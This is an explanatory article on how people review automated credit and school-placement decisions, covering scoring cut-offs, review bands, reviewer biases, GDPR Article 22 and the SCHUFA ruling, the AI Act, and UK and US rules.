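# Human review of automated decisions in lending and school placement

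## How scores decide loans and school places

In human review of automated decisions, a person examines an outcome that a computer system has produced about someone and changes it where necessary. Lenders and education authorities both use such systems, and both rely largely on scores. A score is a number, computed from data about a person, that predicts or rates something, such as whether the person will repay a loan or pass a course. The lender or college compares the score with a cut-off, the value at which the outcome changes. If the computer settles the matter without real human judgment, the decision is automated, even when an employee completes the final step.

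### One loan application

Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 experts on consumer lending in Germany for *Crediting Humans*. One, a bank adviser, described an applicant who was about to retire and had accepted a severance payment from his employer. His pension would start in ten months, and the payment easily covered the gap, but the application form did not allow for this. Another expert complained that online forms have no free-text box, so anything the fields do not cover is lost at the first step.

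Once the form is complete, the bank gets a credit score from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments. In Germany the bureau is usually Schufa. The three main American bureaus are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. The best-known American score is FICO, whose classic version runs from 300 to 850, with higher scores indicating lower risk. According to *Scoring and Modeling* (2024, with text dating from March 2007), a chapter of the examiners' manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, FICO scores rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt in the 24 months after scoring. The ranking depends on accurate and complete reports. If a card company does not report a customer's credit limit, the model may use the customer's highest past balance instead. The customer then seems close to the limit,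 and the score can drop for no good reason.

Next the bank computes its own score. The German banks use income, spending and the history of the applicant's account. In a version the FDIC describes, the bank adds up points for years in the job, years at the address, owning or renting, and income. To set the points, analysts label past customers good or bad (bad might mean 90 days behind on payments, or a debt the bank has written off) and look for the answers that separate the two groups. None of this requires machine learning. The experts told Züger and colleagues that the German systems run on fixed rules that follow management's instructions, although some of the staff who use them every day call them AI.

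A score only ranks applicants, so someone still has to choose the cut-off. A bank has to check its own records to learn how often loans at a given score go bad. In the FDIC's example, a bureau's chart predicts that one in 20 customers with a certain score will go bad, but the bank finds that five in 20 do. Management then weighs the revenue from approving more people against the losses from the extra bad loans. A rejection just below the cut-off therefore depends on how much risk the bank will accept as well as on its forecast about the applicant.

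The lender approves applicants who score at or above the cut-off and rejects the rest. Some lenders add a third outcome, referral, in which a person decides. They may refer everyone whose score falls in a band around the cut-off, or everyone for whom the system produces no clear answer, as the German banks with the traffic lights do. The man with the severance payment would probably not have qualified for referral. His form showed no income, and the adviser expected the system to reject such a case every time unless a person overruled it.

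### One school place

Computers do three separate jobs in education, and a reviewer has something different to check in each.

Some automated systems mark tests or essays. Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez report in *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (2024) that at least 71% of US colleges use a test to sort students into courses. The most common is ACCUPLACER, a multiple-choice test that adapts its questions to the student's answers. Students who score above the college's cut-off start in the college-level course, while those below it go into a remedial course, which costs tuition and earns no credit towards a degree. Anyone who doubts a mark can, in principle, mark the answers again.

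When a score predicts how a student will do, a reviewer cannot settle whether it is right by re-marking an exam script. For seven community colleges in New York State, Bergman and colleagues built formulas that estimated each student's chance of earning a C or better in the first college-level course. The inputs varied by college and included test scores, school grades and the years since leaving school. In their simplified illustration, students take college-level maths if their predicted chance is at least 60%. The algorithm that England's exam regulator used to standardise grades in 2020 was also closer to prediction than to marking. A reviewer can still ask whether the data were right and whether the forecast makes sense for the student.

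Matching means giving out a limited number of places. A New York City eighth-grader, usually about 13, submits a ranked list chosen from over 900 high-school programmes. Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* that many high-performing programmes require both good grades and a favourable lottery number. The city now shows applicants their estimated chance at each programme, where "High" means at least 99% and "Low" means less than 1%. After the deadline, a central computer program processes all the lists together and assigns the places.

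The usual procedure is deferred acceptance. Every pupil applies to the first school on their list. Each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. The school compares these new applicants with the pupils it was holding and may reject a pupil it had kept earlier. When the rejections stop, the provisional places become final. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026) gives an example with three pupils and three schools of one seat each. Carl holds the seat at School A for two rounds. Then Bob displaces Ann at School B, Ann applies to School A, where she has priority over Carl, and Carl ends up at School C, his second choice.

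School matching also has cut-offs, though nobody sets them in advance. In the lottery version that *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Assignments with Endogenous School Priorities* (2026) analyses, a school's cut-off is the lowest lottery number that still makes a pupil eligible, and it depends on who else applied. This complicates review because correcting one pupil's priority at a school could change where another pupil goes, whereas a bank can reverse one refusal without affecting its other customers.

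### Wrong refusals and wrong acceptances

A lender makes a wrong refusal when it turns away someone who would have repaid, and a wrong acceptance when it lends to someone who then defaults. Colleges make the same two errors, which Bergman and colleagues call "under placing" students who could have passed the college-level course and "over placing" students who were unlikely to pass. For a given scoring system, moving the cut-off reduces one error but increases the other. A stricter bank, for example, has fewer defaults but refuses more people who would have repaid. Reducing both errors requires better information, which is the main thing a human reviewer might add.

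The definitions fit school matching less well, because matching doesn't necessarily involve a prediction. An error in matching usually means that the authority had a wrong fact, such as an address or exam mark, or misapplied its own criteria, and gave the place to a child with a weaker claim.

Lenders discover wrong acceptances when borrowers stop paying, but they almost never discover wrong refusals. A refused applicant has no repayment record, so the lender's files don't show who among the refused would have been a good customer. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the 2012 files of LendingClub, a US online lender, which contain 53,367 loans with a known outcome, 8,644 of them defaults, and 337,277 rejected applications. For about 86% of the people in that data, nobody can say whether the decision was right. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, describes a German bank that accepted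 4,000 of 9,780 applicants and saw 169 of them default. Nobody knows how many of the other 5,780 would have defaulted.

Lenders can't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so they make assumptions about it, a practice known as reject inference. They could find out by lending to some of these applicants, but the FDIC considers that too expensive if the only purpose is a better model. Bücker's paper gives a reason to distrust one well-regarded statistical alternative, which requires a characteristic that helps predict repayment but had no influence of its own on the bank's decision. A 2013 analysis of the German data, which Bücker co-wrote, used the number of months at the current address. On re-examination, neither this nor any other characteristic in the data met the requirement. Bücker argues that this was inevitable because a bank selects applicants on whatever predicts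 repayment, so any characteristic that helps the forecast will also have influenced the selection. If that is right, a lender's figures for its own accuracy are based on data about the applicants it accepted and guesses about those it rejected.

College records have the same gap, because they cannot show whether a student placed in the remedial course would have passed the college-level one. However, Bergman and colleagues ran an experiment that randomly assigned 12,526 students to placement by the usual test or by the formula. The formula changed the English placement of about 55% of the students it handled, nine times out of ten to a higher level. It changed the maths placement of 23%, two thirds of them to a higher level. Pass rates hardly changed. Where the two methods disagreed, students whom only the formula would have let into the college-level course passed more often than students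 whom only the test would have let in, by 10 percentage points in maths and 12 in English. The test had therefore been keeping out many students who would have passed.

The experiment also showed that missing outcomes nearly doubled the model's prediction error for English but made almost no difference for maths, even though the colleges and method were the same. This makes it hard to give a rule of thumb for how much missing outcomes distort a model.

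### Three points at which a person can enter

A person can review a case before the decision takes effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats review at this stage as potentially the most consequential, because the reviewer can still prevent the harm. But the reviewer may not have the power to do so. HIIG, the Berlin institute that ran the German study, summarizes it in *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025). According to the summary, front-desk staff can see the scores but normally cannot decide a clear case, while risk analysts make the final decision on unclear ones. At the seven New York colleges, the software worked out the placement right after the exam. Teaching staff had used their judgment earlier, when they chose the cut-offs.

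A person can also review a decision after someone challenges it. *School Choice with Appeals* (2026) models admissions as a match followed by an appeals stage. Figures from England give a sense of how many families might want to appeal. According to the Department for Education's *Primary and secondary school applications and offers*, 83.6% of applicants for secondary places in September 2026 received an offer from their first preference and 96.4% from some school on their list, which leaves 12.8% with a lower preference and 3.6% with no offer from their list. Challenges are a biased source of cases because they come from people who know they can complain and have the energy to do it, and hardly anyone complains about a loan they should not have got.

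The remaining option is an audit, in which someone examines many past decisions together. The FDIC suggests a simple version that calculates the share of late payers at each score level and checks that it rises as scores get worse. An audit can reveal faults that no single file would show. However, it usually comes too late to help the people in the files, and an audit of repayment has no repayment data for applicants the lender refused.

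### How reviewers go wrong

An override is a decision by the person with the final say that departs from the outcome the system recommends. Bankers call it a low-side override when they approve someone below the cut-off and a high-side override when they refuse someone above it. Overrides can help when the reviewer knows something that the score leaves out, as with the man with the severance payment. The FDIC's objection is that a bank with a great many overrides might as well have no cut-off, and can no longer measure whether its scoring works. After a low-side override, the bank eventually learns from the loan whether the reviewer was right. After a high-side override, it doesn't see whether the applicant would have repaid, so a reviewer who is too harsh may never get any evidence of it.

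Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. The EDPS traces it to trust in the system's apparent expertise, which is strongest when the calculation is hard or the reviewer feels unqualified to question it. Staff may also fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct. In an experiment cited by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists. Lending differs from medicine, but a busy loan reviewer with a machine's answer already on the screen is in much the same situation.

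Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard a system's output even when following it would give better results. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is the standard demonstration. In the first of its five studies, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer and forecast how well real past applicants had done there. Some of them first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result each time. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. The model beat the human forecasters in all five studies, but people who had watched it work, and had therefore seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it. This held even for those who had seen it do better than the human. However, these participants chose a method once, for ten forecasts together, while a loan officer chooses again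 with every file and could distrust the model in general but still follow it most of the time.

Reviewers sometimes follow wrong advice and sometimes reject right advice. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) calls these "overrelying" and "underrelying", and Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, finds both in economic experiments from 2020 to 2026. This makes the most easily available statistic, the share of cases in which reviewers override the system, hard to interpret. If a tenth of a system's recommendations are wrong and its reviewer overrides a tenth of all recommendations, the reviewer may have caught every mistake or may have changed only recommendations that were right.

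## Establishing whether there is a right to human review

A borrower refused a loan or a pupil given an unwanted school place may have a right to human review, depending on the country, on how far the decision was automated and, in some places, on whether it concerns credit or education. In the European Union, the first provision to check is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main EU law on personal data. It has applied since May 2018 and covers both lenders and schools, whether or not their software counts as artificial intelligence.

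### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or "similarly significant" effects on them. The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit bureau. It was the first opportunity for the EU's highest court, the CJEU, to interpret the article, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). The Court held that Article 22 applies only when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

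In lending, the seriousness of the effect is rarely in doubt. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. (Recitals explain an EU law and guide how courts read it, but are not binding by themselves.) For education, guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 list university admission. A school place presumably counts too, and placement in a remedial course might, given how it could disadvantage the student. A mark in a weekly quiz almost certainly doesn't have a serious enough effect.

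The word "solely" is harder to interpret. Under the 2018 guidelines, human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if the person has the authority and competence to change the outcome and considers all the relevant data. A token gesture, such as an employee clicking "confirm", is not enough, although it would be if "solely" were read literally.

A bank whose system refuses everyone below the cut-off without human review is therefore taking decisions solely by automated means. If the system refers a doubtful case to a risk analyst who weighs it and decides, the decision falls outside the article. A school match looks more like the automatic refusals, because no official considers any one child. Officials chose the priority rules beforehand, but they did so for everybody, and it is hard to see that as a human decision about a particular pupil. This is an interpretation of the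 text and not settled law.

Although the article is worded as a right, the CJEU treats it as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation that wants to automate a decision must therefore find an exception that permits this before the system goes live.

### SCHUFA and the clerk's signature

The woman in the case, known only as OQ, applied for a loan, and the lender refused after receiving negative information about her from Schufa. She asked Schufa to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. Schufa sent her the score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only informed its clients, who made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. OQ went to the administrative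 court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants a loan. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that Schufa produced the score automatically. On the score's effect, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

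The Court was also worried that applicants could be left without an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bureau would not have to explain its logic to the applicant, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how the bureau calculates the score.

The case was about a bureau, and the judges did not have to consider what a bank clerk does with the score. But their reasoning creates a problem for banks that rely on a clerk's signature. If the decision is made when the bureau produces the score, signing it afterwards does not make it a human decision. The clerk would have to regularly reach a different result from the score when the rest of the file supports one.

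Boardman and Lölfing, lawyers at Bird & Bird, argue in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that, under the judgment, a score falls outside Article 22 if lenders attach significant weight to other factors. They also question the Court's premise, because in their experience bureaus' contracts typically forbid lenders to decide on the score alone. Their reading seems right, since the judgment is explicitly about scores on which the lender "draws strongly". The contracts are weaker evidence because they record what lenders promised, while the Wiesbaden court was describing what happens to applicants.

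A lender can use its records to check whether the bureau score is deciding its loan applications. It can take the applicants whose score fell short, exclude those it would have refused anyway on income or other grounds, and count how many of the rest got a loan. If hardly any did, the score is deciding the outcome, regardless of the contract's terms or who signs the letter. The Court set no percentage, so a lender that makes an exception for one such applicant in 20 cannot be sure whether the score counts as decisive.

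The CJEU interprets EU law but leaves the dispute to the national court. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* lists the questions left for the Wiesbaden court: whether the score played a determining role in the decision to refuse OQ a loan, whether an exception covered it, and whether Schufa met the conditions of that exception. The Wiesbaden judges already had serious doubts about the German statute that might have supplied the exception, because it regulates how scores are used, not how they are created.

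### What a court looks for in a human reviewer

The clearest ruling on sham review comes from ride-hailing. Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud, but maintained that its staff had been involved. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found for three of the drivers and regarded the human involvement in their cases as little more than symbolic. According to the summary of the ruling in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), nobody had heard the drivers, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

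The court was applying the same article that would apply to a loan refusal, although losing an account is a different kind of harm. The case helps define meaningful human involvement, which means that a reviewer has the authority, information and time to change the outcome. Uber had to prove that there had been real human intervention, and it lost because it could not. A lender or school authority that claims to have human reviewers therefore needs records of what they saw and what they were allowed to do.

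Some existing arrangements would struggle to meet this standard. Front-desk staff at the German banks in Züger and colleagues' study normally cannot decide a clear case, so talking to the customer, however sympathetically, would not take a refusal outside Article 22. The banks' risk analysts are much better placed to meet the standard, provided they have more information than the score.

### The exceptions and the rights that come with them

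Article 22 permits a solely automated decision when it is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. This is the right to human review in the strict sense. It arises because the decision was automated, and the organisation must have someone ready to carry out the review.

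For decisions that a law authorises, the article requires only "suitable measures" and leaves the details to that law. Education authorities will probably rely on this exception, since a state school does not usually have a contract with its pupils. But the CJEU has held that the authorising law must provide at least the same rights to human intervention, a hearing and a challenge. Someone setting up a school match in the EU should find the statute that permits automatic allocation and check that it contains these safeguards, because the exception may not apply without them.

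Consent is a weak basis for automating these decisions. If applicants who decline automated scoring cannot get the loan, they have not agreed freely, which is why Boardman and Lölfing consider consent problematic for credit scores. The same would apply to a family that has to accept the algorithm to get any school place.

In an Austrian case, the contract exception protected one company but not another in the same transaction. A consumer applied online to Unsere Wasserkraft, an energy supplier, and received a confirmation, then a rejection about a minute later. The supplier had used a score from KSV1870, an Austrian credit bureau. The privacy campaign group noyb initiated complaints, which the Austrian data protection authority decided in September 2025. According to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, the authority reconstructed the process and found that no human was involved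 at any stage.

The authority treated both companies as having taken automated decisions. It accepted the supplier's argument that the automatic check was necessary for entering into a contract, but reprimanded the supplier for telling people too little about the check. KSV1870 could not use that argument because it had no contract with the consumer, and it had no statutory authorisation or explicit consent either. The authority therefore barred it from using the complainant's data to calculate scores for automated decisions unless the complainant agrees.

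The order protects one person and comes from a regulator, so courts could still disagree. Even so, it raises a problem for lenders that buy scores from a bureau. Their automatic refusals may be lawful, with human review on request, while the bureau has no lawful basis for supplying the score that triggers them. Lenders could address this by changing their process so that the score no longer determines the result.

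School authorities face two further restrictions. Article 22 allows automated decisions to use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Safeguards are required in either case. A match that gives priority to disabled children uses health data. Recital 71 adds that a solely automated decision covered by Article 22 "should not concern a child". The article contains no such ban, and the 2018 guidelines accept that automation may sometimes be necessary, but they advise organisations generally not to rely on the exceptions when a decision concerns a child. An authority that assigns thirteen-year-olds by computer should at least be able to explain why it departs from this advice.

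### The pending rewrite of Article 22

The EU is amending the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several digital laws. The proposal would have rewritten Article 22 to set out when organisations may take automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to face them. It would also have clarified that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it.

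EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. Turki reports that Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed wording to the Uber case in a study for the European Trade Union Institute. They concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, whether or not a person could have done the job.

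The member states' governments, which negotiate as the Council, have pulled back from part of this. EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the article's structure in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), and Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that a later draft again refers to a right. The Council of the EU's *Presidency Note* (2026), dated 11 June, contains a long list of the draft's simplifications of the GDPR, with no entry for automated decisions. But the easier test of necessity remains in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, where a recital provides that an organisation may automate a decision that a human could also take.

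The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Neither Rudl nor White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, lists Article 22 among the main changes. The June wording is therefore a reasonable guess at the October one, but confirming this requires checking the mandate itself, Council document 14756/26.

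Parliament has not settled its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. noyb's *Ranking* covers more than 1,000 amendments that members of Parliament have tabled on the GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules. Negotiations between the two institutions can begin only once Parliament has settled its position, so the present Article 22 remains law for now.

A designer probably doesn't need to wait for the result. The June draft would make automation easier to justify, but for decisions based on a contract or consent, it keeps the rights to human intervention, to be heard and to contest the decision, so a lender that sets up proper review today would still need it under the draft.

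### A wider right for consumer credit

Since 20 November 2026, borrowers in the EU have had a further right that is easier to trigger. Article 18 of the new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, applies where a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if the decision is not solely automated. It therefore covers a bank whose analyst sees an automated score but makes a genuine decision, a case that falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

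The consumer can demand human intervention from the lender, including an explanation, a chance to give their own view, and a review of both the assessment and the loan decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer, where relevant, that the assessment used automated processing, that they have a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the outcome. Because lenders must tell even customers who have never heard of the GDPR, review requests may become much more common, and they will include cases that a person has already decided.

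The directive covers most consumer credit up to €100,000 but not mortgages, which have their own directive. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to adopt national laws implementing it and a further year before applying them. If a country is late, a borrower generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private bank, so a lender has to check the national statute in each country where it lends. Education has no equivalent to Article 18. A pupil whose teacher confirms a computer's recommendation after real consideration has no EU right to further human review, although national school law may provide one.

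### The AI Act regulates oversight

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the organisations that build and use certain systems. It gives the affected person no general right to have a human review the decision, although Article 86 does give a right to an explanation. Article 2 leaves the GDPR in force alongside the Act, as shown in the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

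The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that qualify. In finance, the list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, except those used to detect fraud. In education, it includes systems that decide admission or assign people to institutions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess the level of education someone should receive, or monitor students for cheating during tests. These categories cover nearly everything lenders and education authorities do with scores.

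Article 14 requires the provider, meaning the organisation that develops a system and markets it or puts it to use under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, which is the bank or school authority running the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

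Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act do not require a person to examine every application. A bank could comply with Article 14 and still refuse most people automatically, in which case Article 22 of the GDPR would apply to those refusals. The two laws work together fairly well in practice, because a court deciding whether a reviewer's involvement was meaningful would look for the same training and authority that Article 26 requires.

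The AI Act's high-risk rules for Annex III uses will apply to lenders and schools from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Parliament approved simplification measures in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July postponed the rules.

Under Article 111 of the 2024 text, a high-risk system that was on the market before the rules began to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The original cutoff was 2 August 2026, the old start date, so an organisation hoping to use this exemption should check the amended article for the current cutoff. It is unclear whether refitting a scorecard to new data each year counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, including state schools and ministries that run admissions, must comply by 2 August 2030 under the 2024 text, even if their design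 does not change.

### Whether a scorecard or a school match is an AI system

All of this applies only if the software is an AI system, and much of the software in this field is simple. The definition in Article 3, which Regulation 2026/1744 left in place, covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. A recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

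The Act therefore does not cover a program that refuses everyone whose income is below a figure set by management. Some of the German banks' fixed rules may be of this kind.

The ordinary scorecard is harder to classify. Running it takes only addition, but the points come from data on past customers, and learning from data is the standard example of inference. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition do not settle this. They treat machine learning as inference, but they exclude some basic statistical methods and mention linear and logistic regression in a passage about optimisation. Logistic regression is the classic method for building scorecards. If that passage removed every such scorecard from the Act, the credit entry in Annex III would lose much of its purpose, which is a good reason not to rely on the passage. The formulas that Bergman and colleagues built to predict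 students' grades would raise the same question in Europe.

Deferred acceptance, the usual school-matching procedure, is probably not an AI system, because people wrote every step of it and it makes no predictions. Annex III lists the assignment of people to educational institutions, but a listed use is high-risk only if an AI system performs it. A match may still use an AI system's output, for instance where a model's prediction of a pupil's performance affects the pupil's priority. The authority would then have to comply with the high-risk requirements for the predictive model, even if the matching program itself was exempt.

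If an organisation concludes that its software is not AI, that only settles whether the AI Act applies. Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive refer to automated processing, which a spreadsheet can do.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. The new articles removed the general prohibition on significant automated decisions. A lender or school may now make such decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, and the old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data.

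An organisation that takes a significant decision based solely on automated processing must still tell the person about it and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The new text defines a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. When organisations judge whether human involvement was meaningful, they must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations that specify what does or does not count as meaningful.

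For someone setting up review, the British position is therefore close to the EU's contract exception, as automation is allowed but a person must be available afterwards. British courts may take SCHUFA into account, but it does not bind them because it came after Brexit. It is unsettled whether a British credit bureau makes a decision when it sends a lender a score. The new EU directive also does not cover British lenders unless they lend to consumers in a member state. A British borrower therefore has no data protection right to a second review if a bank employee has genuinely considered the case.

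### The United States

No US federal law gives people a general right to human review of an automated decision. Lenders must send an adverse action notice with the main reasons for a refusal, and consumers can dispute errors in their credit reports, but neither rule requires the lender to have a person reconsider the application. In education, federal law lets parents and older students challenge inaccurate records but does not give them a hearing on whether a placement was a good decision. Any right to review therefore has to come from state law, a contract or the institution's own rules.

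Colorado came closest to a broad right with its 2024 act on artificial intelligence, SB 24-205, which covers "consequential decisions", including those on lending and access to education. If a high-risk system contributes to an adverse decision, the person is entitled to the reasons, an opportunity to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Banks already subject to equivalent rules from their supervisors count as compliant.

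Colorado legislators first set the act to take effect on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 they postponed it to 30 June 2026. In 2026 the state moved to replace the act with a narrower law on automated decision-making, with a proposed start date of 1 January 2027. The federal government has also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A lender or college in Colorado should confirm which law is in force before it builds an appeals process around either one.

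California's privacy agency issued the state's rules under its consumer privacy act. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, including those about lending and education. Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. People have a right to opt out of the automated decision, but a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the result. Because businesses can choose which to offer, not everyone has a right to human review. Schools and employers can also rely on a separate exception for certain assessments in admissions and hiring.

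California's definition of human involvement is unusually concrete. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the decision legally counts as automated.

However, the rules cover fewer lenders and schools than the list of decisions suggests. The privacy act exempts personal information governed by the federal financial privacy law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes most of what a consumer gives a bank in a loan application. The privacy act also applies only to for-profit businesses above a certain size, so it does not cover public school districts, state universities such as the University of California, or most private non-profit colleges. It could cover a commercial training provider.

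### The rules side by side

| Jurisdiction and law | Trigger | Right or duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, in lending or education | Prohibited unless an exception applies; then human intervention, a hearing and a way to contest | 25 May 2018; amendment pending |
| EU: Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing; no mortgages, no education | Human intervention, including review of the assessment and the decision | 20 November 2026, through national law |
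| EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk AI system for credit scoring or for the listed education uses | Duty to provide competent human oversight; no general individual right to review | 2 December 2027; special rules for existing systems |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement, in lending or education | Information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest | 5 February 2026 |
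| US: federal law | None | No general right to human review | None |
| Colorado: SB 24-205 | Adverse decision to which a high-risk AI system contributed, in lending or education | Appeal, with human review where technically feasible | 30 June 2026 after a postponement; confirm whether a replacement applies |
| California: privacy agency rules | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions; most bank application data and non-profit or public education exempt | Opt-out, or an appeal to a human with power to overturn; some exceptions | Compliance by 1 January 2027 |

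## Choosing which cases a person reviews

Legal rights to human review mostly protect people who ask for it. For everyone else, the lender or education authority decides which cases a person reviews. Reviewing more cases reduces errors only where the reviewer is wrong less often than the model.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose, with invented figures, that a lender receives 10,000 applications a month. Its model makes low-confidence decisions on 2,000 of them and gets 35 in every 100 of those wrong, while a reviewer would get 25 wrong. Every 100 reviews of low-confidence cases remove ten errors. The model makes high-confidence decisions on the other 8,000 and gets 5 in every 100 wrong. A reviewer, who is sometimes tired or reads too much into a file, would get 8 wrong, so every 100 reviews of these cases add three errors. A lender can do the same calculation with its own figures.

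| Cases that a person decides | Reviews | Hours, at 30 minutes each | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,100 |
| All applications | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,140 |
| All 4,000 refusals, 1,000 of them uncertain | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,090 |
| All uncertain cases | 2,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 1,000 applications picked at random | 1,000 | 500 | 1,104 |
| 1,000 of the uncertain cases | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |

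Reviewing everything takes 5,000 hours and leaves the lender with more errors than no review at all. Reviewing every refusal is easier to defend, because nobody is refused a loan until a person has looked at the file. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures American home loans, uses a similar rule. According to *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025), its scorecard has only two results, "Accept" and "Refer", and a person must examine every application marked "Refer". In the example, though, reviewing the refusals takes 2,000 hours and removes only ten errors on balance, and nobody looks for wrong acceptances.

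If the lender has time to review only 1,000 cases, it does best to choose uncertain ones. This removes 100 errors, whereas choosing at random would add four.

The table counts every error equally, but a default usually costs a lender more than a lost customer does. A lender should multiply the number of errors of each type by their cost, then compare the saving with the cost of review. If half an hour of a reviewer's time costs €25, reviewing 100 uncertain cases costs €2,500 and removes ten errors, so it pays only if those errors would cost more than €250 each on average. An education authority has no price for a wrong placement and has to judge how much a student's lost term matters.

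### Yellow lights at German banks

A review band is the range of scores or uncertain cases that an organisation sends to a person. Through 13 interviews with 19 experts and a roundtable with 13 participants, Züger and colleagues found that German banks use one for consumer loans. The system shows a green light if staff should generally approve the loan and a red light if they should reject it. A yellow light means the system has no clear recommendation, and the loan officer passes the application to a risk analyst, who considers additional criteria and can decide largely independently of the system.

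American car lenders work in a similar way. Khoei describes systems that approve or reject many applications automatically and forward others to a credit analyst. They also forward applications with incomplete or inconsistent data, such as a Social Security number that does not match the address. The analyst, who cannot see everything behind the algorithm's recommendation, makes a separate assessment and may contact the dealer to resolve the discrepancy. Forwarding applications with data problems is useful because a person can find new information about them.

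The German study did not measure how many applications get a yellow light or how the resulting loans perform. It therefore shows how a band operates, but not whether the analysts make better decisions than the system would have.

### How to tell which cases are uncertain

The simplest band of scores to send for review is the one just above and below the cut-off. Another approach is to let the model abstain, or give no recommendation, when the uncertainty of its prediction exceeds a set level. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy. If *p* is the predicted chance of default, entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). It is 0 when *p* is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 50%.

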